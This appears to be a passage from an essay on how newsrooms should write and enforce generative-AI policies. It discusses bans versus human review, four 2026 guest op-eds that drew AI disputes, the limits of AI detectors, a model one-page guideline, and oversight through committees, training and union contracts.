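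Other publishers allow AI in writing if people review the result. Tobitt reports that staff at Cleveland.com's Express Desk review and edit content that AI tools help to produce, and that reporters at the Australian magazine publisher Are Media may use AI to refine their wording.

A ban is easy to remember, leaves reviewers with fewer AI drafts to check, and gives readers the human writing that many of them believe they are paying for. The case for allowing AI with review is strongest for routine news, because a local paper that can't send a reporter to every council meeting might cover more of them with an AI tool. Eileen O'Reilly of Axios, which does not publish AI-written text, hopes that AI summaries of meeting transcripts will show reporters what to follow up. That would provide much of the same coverage without AI drafts.

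Bans are hard to enforce. Berlingske forbade using AI to write articles, but one of its reporters still published a section that a tool had made up. Staff who break a ban also have a reason to hide it, so the source record will be wrong in the cases where an editor most needs it. Allowing AI without a proper check can also fail. In July 2026, *Marie Claire Australia* published a chatbot's comment on its own rewording in the middle of a film article. Are Media said the reporter had broken no AI policy, which suggests that its policy did not make anyone read the final version closely enough.

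Whether a newsroom should allow AI drafts therefore depends largely on whether it has people to check them. If it does, it can allow them for routine news based on documents. If it doesn't, a ban is safer, even if some staff ignore it. Fact-checking is not enough for opinion columns, reviews, advice and personal essays, because readers are promised the work of a particular author.

### Four guest articles

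The rules are hardest to apply to guest contributors, who don't work in the newsroom and may never have seen its guideline. Four cases from 2026 had very different outcomes.

| Contributor and outlet | What AI is reported to have done | What the outlet did |
|---|---|---|
| Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey, March | Proofread her article and suggested subheadings and some phrasings | Removed it and three earlier articles |
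| Cath Ellis, *Sydney Morning Herald*, June | Turned her ideas and earlier material into early drafts | Removed the article |
| Ricardo Hausmann, *Financial Times*, August | Condensed a longer draft | Kept the article and added a note that AI use had broken its code |
| Stanley Druckenmiller, *Wall Street Journal*, August | Helped to write it, though he rejected some suggestions | Kept the article without a note and defended it |

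Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, seems by her own account to have used AI least, but she lost the most articles. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, had alleged that AI wrote much of one of them. Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that the site had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the article and needed to be clearer with new contributors. *The Saturday Paper*, another Australian publication, kept its article by Tarnawsky online with a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus, which its publisher does not allow.

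Ellis, who oversees academic quality and integrity at Western Sydney University, had urged students not to "outsource [their] thinking". She had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot, and its summary became the basis for early drafts. The university called this appropriate. According to Information Age, Ellis told the *Herald* that she had written the article "with" AI, not "by" it, and that she would not have submitted it had she known the newspaper's rules. Plagiarism Today's *When AI Policies Collide* (2026) argues that Ellis and the university should have checked those rules, and that the newspaper should do more to tell guest authors about them. The *Herald* complained partly because neither Ellis nor the university had disclosed the use of AI.

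Hausmann, a Harvard economist, wrote his own draft and then used an AI tool to shorten it. The detector Pangram estimated that 79% of the published column was AI text, which shows how much of an author's wording can disappear this way.

Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, criticised the US Treasury secretary's plan to buy back government bonds. He compared using AI to using a calculator and told an interviewer that the piece carried his name and was his message. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, said what mattered was whether a contribution reflected the author's "original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it. The *Journal*'s newsroom has a different AI policy, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

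All four contributors could probably pass Gigot's test, because each was writing about their own subject and claimed the ideas as their own, but they would all break a complete ban. Both rules are simple, but neither distinguishes a suggested subheading from a machine-written draft.

Supporters of Gigot's position can point to ghostwriting. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, quotes the newsletter writer Richard Tofel's observation that AI-written op-eds, opinion pieces by outside contributors, resemble ghostwritten ones, though Kennedy himself wants original writing, or at least full disclosure of who wrote it. The comparison is a fair criticism of newspapers, which have long printed speechwriters' prose under politicians' names. Helen Jung, an editor at *The Oregonian*, thinks this practice would make it hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing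 their work with AI, but she still objects to AI generating the argument or the draft.

Jung's distinction works reasonably well for the four cases. It would allow Tarnawsky's use of AI, as she describes it. It would not allow Ellis's, because the tool produced early drafts, and probably not Druckenmiller's. Hausmann's case is borderline because he wrote a full draft and the tool then rewrote much of it. To settle such cases in advance, a guideline should state whether contributors may use AI to shorten a piece.

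Other American papers are stricter than the *Journal*. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which reports on the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 newspapers whether they would follow the *Journal*'s approach, and none of those who replied was willing. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises their answers. *USA Today* accepts AI help only with basic spelling and grammar. The *Los Angeles Times* allows AI for research and reporting, but does not allow generated text.

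The *New York Times* goes further. In May 2026 it emailed freelancers a reminder that they may not submit anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced, or anything they have put into an AI tool. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) connects the reminder to the *Times*'s recent errors. The email, which Futurism obtained, still allowed "high-level" brainstorming. The ban on inputs protects unpublished work from AI companies, but it also stops someone writing in a second language from using a chatbot to find mistakes in a finished draft.

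Editors can't rely on detectors to enforce any of these rules. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram rated 10 of 310 recent guest pieces in three American papers as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. These ratings suggest that a ban doesn't keep AI text out, but they don't show which contributors broke a rule. The *Denver Post* screens submissions, but its opinion editor, Megan Schrader, is certain it has unknowingly published AI writing.

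A flag from an AI detector is especially hard to act on when the writer denies using AI. On 25 November the *Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, and the detector Pangram rated over 70% of the text as likely AI-generated. Alpert told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that he had not used AI for that essay or for any of the others Futurism had tested, many of which Pangram rated even higher. Several flags are stronger evidence than one, but a detector that misreads somebody's style may misread it every time. Alpert also said the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the editors. Earlier drafts and the file's editing history would be better evidence than running the detector again.

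### Principles or specific rules

Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that newsrooms should use principles instead of rules, because lists of dos and don'ts quickly become outdated. He doubts that anyone at Zetland ever looks at its AI policy. The company relies instead on ingrained editorial ethics, regular discussion and a group of staff who share what they have learned.

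He is right that specific rules become outdated. In August 2024 the British magazine publisher Future (2024) forbade its editors to rewrite existing articles with AI. Future says its current rules allow AI to turn finished, human-written text into social media posts or condensed sections, but still not to generate an article from scratch. Zetland has had to revise its principles too.

Zetland's approach probably suits a company whose staff know one another and talk about their work, but it doesn't help a professor who writes one column for a newspaper and has never met the editor. It also depends on people noticing that a principle applies, which Benj Edwards may not have done at Ars Technica when he pasted a blog post into ChatGPT. The site's new rule on attributed material explicitly mentions extracting and summarising, so a reporter who does either knows that it applies.

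Specific rules can fail as well, as Berlingske's did. They can't anticipate every new tool, and journalists won't remember a long list of them. A practical answer is to write specific rules for the few uses that cause the worst errors, and to use one or two principles for everything else. One principle could be that nobody publishes a statement they can't trace to a source, which would cover a new kind of tool until the newsroom has written a rule for it.

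### Turning a vague clause into a rule

A guideline might say "Journalists may make appropriate use of AI with human oversight", which is the kind of clause that CNTI criticised. A reporter can't tell from it whether transcribing an interview is allowed, whether reading the transcript once counts as oversight, or whether oversight is the reporter's job or the editor's.

A usable rule names the task, the check, the person and the record:

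"You may transcribe an on-the-record interview with a tool on our approved list. Before filing the story, the reporter who did the interview must listen to every quoted passage and correct any errors in the transcript. The reporter must also enter the time of each quotation and their initials in the source record."

The longer version takes about ten seconds more to read, but an editor can later check whether the reporter followed it by looking for a time beside each quotation.

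*Template for a basic newsroom generative AI policy* (McBride, Mahadevan and Elkins, 2024), from the American journalism institute Poynter, is a useful starting point. It has blanks for the person in charge, the approved tools and the decision on each task. It also includes a form for proposing a new use, with questions about how staff will check the facts, which journalists and editors will be responsible, what could go wrong and what would prevent it.

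Some clauses in the template still need work. It requires everything to be replicable, which chatbot answers often aren't, so newsrooms will have to accept a saved prompt and output instead. It also asks staff to fill in the form even for uses it generally permits, such as headline ideas. Staff on a busy desk will soon stop doing that, so it makes more sense to require the form once for each new kind of use.

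Newsrooms should also keep their public statement separate from their instructions to staff. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* says that journalists "strive to verify" AI output and use AI images "sparingly". Readers may find this reassuring, but a picture editor can't tell from "sparingly" whether to publish a particular image.

A quick way to find vague clauses is to give two reporters the same five invented situations and ask them separately whether the guideline allows each one. If they disagree about a situation, the clause that covers it needs rewriting.

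### A one-page guideline

This model guideline is for an invented local newspaper that allows AI to draft some routine news. A newspaper that can't check such drafts would move them from rule 3 to rule 4.

**The Oakdale Herald: using AI**

*In force from 1 January 2027. Next review: 1 July 2027. The editor-in-chief answers for everything we publish. Ask Maria Kent, the AI editor, if you are unsure. The duty editor can switch off any AI tool at any time.*

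1. **Tools.** Use only the tools on our list, and only through the paper's accounts. Never put a confidential source's material or a victim's details into an outside tool.
2. **Allowed.** You may use AI to transcribe on-the-record interviews, search public documents, check spelling and suggest headlines. Listen to every passage you quote.
3. **Allowed with conditions.** You may use AI to translate our stories if somebody who reads both languages compares the versions. You may use it to draft routine news from public documents or your own notes. Leave quotations out of the notes and add them yourself. A second person checks every claim and signs the record.
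4. **Forbidden.** Don't use AI to supply, extract or summarise what a named person said or thinks. Don't use it to write opinion, reviews, advice or personal essays, or to alter news photographs. Don't let it publish anything automatically about a death, crime or illness.
5. **Record.** For each statement, enter the original source, any tool involved and the checker's initials. Delete what you can't trace. Save the prompt and the output.
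6. **Contributors.** You may use AI to check your own complete draft and suggest changes, which you make yourself. Don't use it to write, restructure or shorten the piece. When you submit, tell us who or what wrote the first draft, and what any AI tool did. Keep your drafts.
7. **Labels.** The duty editor decides whether a story needs a label and writes what AI did and who checked it.
8. **Mistakes.** Tell the duty editor at once. We treat an error you report differently from one you hide.
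9. **New uses.** Send Maria the form. You will have an answer within ten working days.

The guideline makes the editor-in-chief responsible for errors because a tool can't be held accountable. *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, a page from the British press regulator IPSO, likewise states that responsibility for published content always rests with the publisher. The question about who or what wrote the first draft covers speechwriters as well as chatbots, so the newspaper treats a minister and a retired teacher alike.

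Suppose Hausmann had offered his column to the *Herald*. The commissioning editor sends him rule 6 with the commission, and he has to answer its questions when he submits. He reports that he used AI to condense a longer draft he had written. The rule doesn't allow that, so the editor asks for the longer draft and cuts it, as editors ordinarily do. Hausmann approves the cuts, and the paper publishes his column without a note. This takes perhaps an hour of the editor's time.

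If the contributor had not mentioned the AI tool and a detector had flagged the column, the editor would have asked for the drafts that rule 6 tells contributors to keep. If the drafts had shown his own text beside a much smoother short version, the editor could again have worked from the original. If he could not produce any drafts, the paper could have declined the piece for that reason, without accusing him of lying.

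Druckenmiller was open about using AI when a reporter asked, and he might well have been as open with an editor who asked before publication. The *Herald* could then have requested a version in his own words or interviewed him instead. A paper that is willing to publish his argument even if he uses AI to write it can say so in its rules and label the column so that readers know.

### Keeping the guideline in use

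#### Contributors' terms

The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) applies to all contributors as well as editorial employees, but the rule only works if contributors know about it. Crikey had not sent its rules, and Ellis said she had not known the *Herald*'s. A link in an email footer isn't enough. Contributors should have to answer a question about AI before the paper accepts a piece, and freelancers' contracts should include the rule. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires all the student newspaper's staff to sign it when they join, and bars publication of any work that breaks it.

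#### Training

Reuters requires all staff to take an updated introductory AI course every year, and holds monthly meetings and regular demonstrations. Tess Jeffers, who leads newsroom AI at the *Wall Street Journal*, told CJR that sessions in which colleagues show how they use the tools work even better than formal training for a busy newsroom. In a survey by FT Strategies, the most common barriers to adopting AI were skills gaps (61%), cultural resistance (52%) and unclear uses (45%). Training can help with all of these, but it should also include real failures. Reporters who find the errors in an AI summary of their own story may remember the lesson longer than those who watch a presentation about fabrication.

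La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation, has a customised chatbot that answers journalists' questions about when they may use AI. It saves staff from searching a long document, but it can give wrong answers, so it should quote the relevant clause and refer unclear cases to a person.

#### Approval and the off switch

At Reuters, the editor-in-chief chairs an AI governance committee that meets monthly. The committee tests the tools that staff use or build against the agency's standards, gives feedback before approving them, and can use the agency's kill switch if a tool goes wrong. At a small paper, an editor and a reporter can do the same in a half-hour monthly meeting.

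Such a committee can also deal with purchasing, which most policies neglect. Before approving a tool, it can run twenty of the paper's old stories through it, compare the results with another product, and ask where the text goes and whether the supplier can change its terms. It also needs to watch software the paper already has, because McBride and colleagues point out that companies keep adding AI to existing publishing and photo-editing programs. The picture desk may get a new AI tool through an ordinary update, without the committee's approval.

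A committee's membership affects which problems it notices. CNTI cites studies of newsroom social media policies whose gaps probably arose because the editors who wrote the rules had different experiences from the reporters who followed them. The *Wall Street Journal*'s task force includes AI sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a centre for journalism ethics at Columbia University, recommends rotating members so that nobody gains too much power. The Reuters Institute cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which 57% had no AI representation in their organisation, so many would be starting from scratch.

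#### Regular review

The *Wall Street Journal* puts a "last updated" date on each version of its guideline and aims to review it every six months or after a big change in the technology. Six months seems about right for specific rules, given how much Future's rules changed after August 2024. The committee can use source records, corrections and questions from staff for its review. If nobody has followed a rule for six months, it may be too hard to follow, so the committee should find out why before repeating it.

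#### Union agreements

Management can usually change a guideline whenever it likes, but not a union contract. Politico's contract with its journalists' union required 60 days' notice of certain uses of AI and human oversight when AI helped to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the agreement with its live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and with the report-writing tool for subscribers that had invented a lobbying campaign by basket-weavers.

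In the arbitration, an outsider judged whether Politico had kept its promises. A newsroom's own committee can't provide that independent judgment if the editor-in-chief both chairs it and wants the product. Staff elsewhere want similar protection. In March 2026 the union at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, authorised a strike over its AI demands, the first such vote in an American newsroom, according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit news site, gave union and management equal representation on the committee that is writing its policy.

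A contract usually lasts several years, so it suits obligations that should outlast a change of software better than rules about particular tools. These obligations could include notice before a new AI product starts, human review of what it publishes, a reporter's right to remove their byline, and what happens to jobs. The guideline can then cover the tasks and change every six months. Both documents should protect a reporter who refuses to confirm a check they had no time to do.
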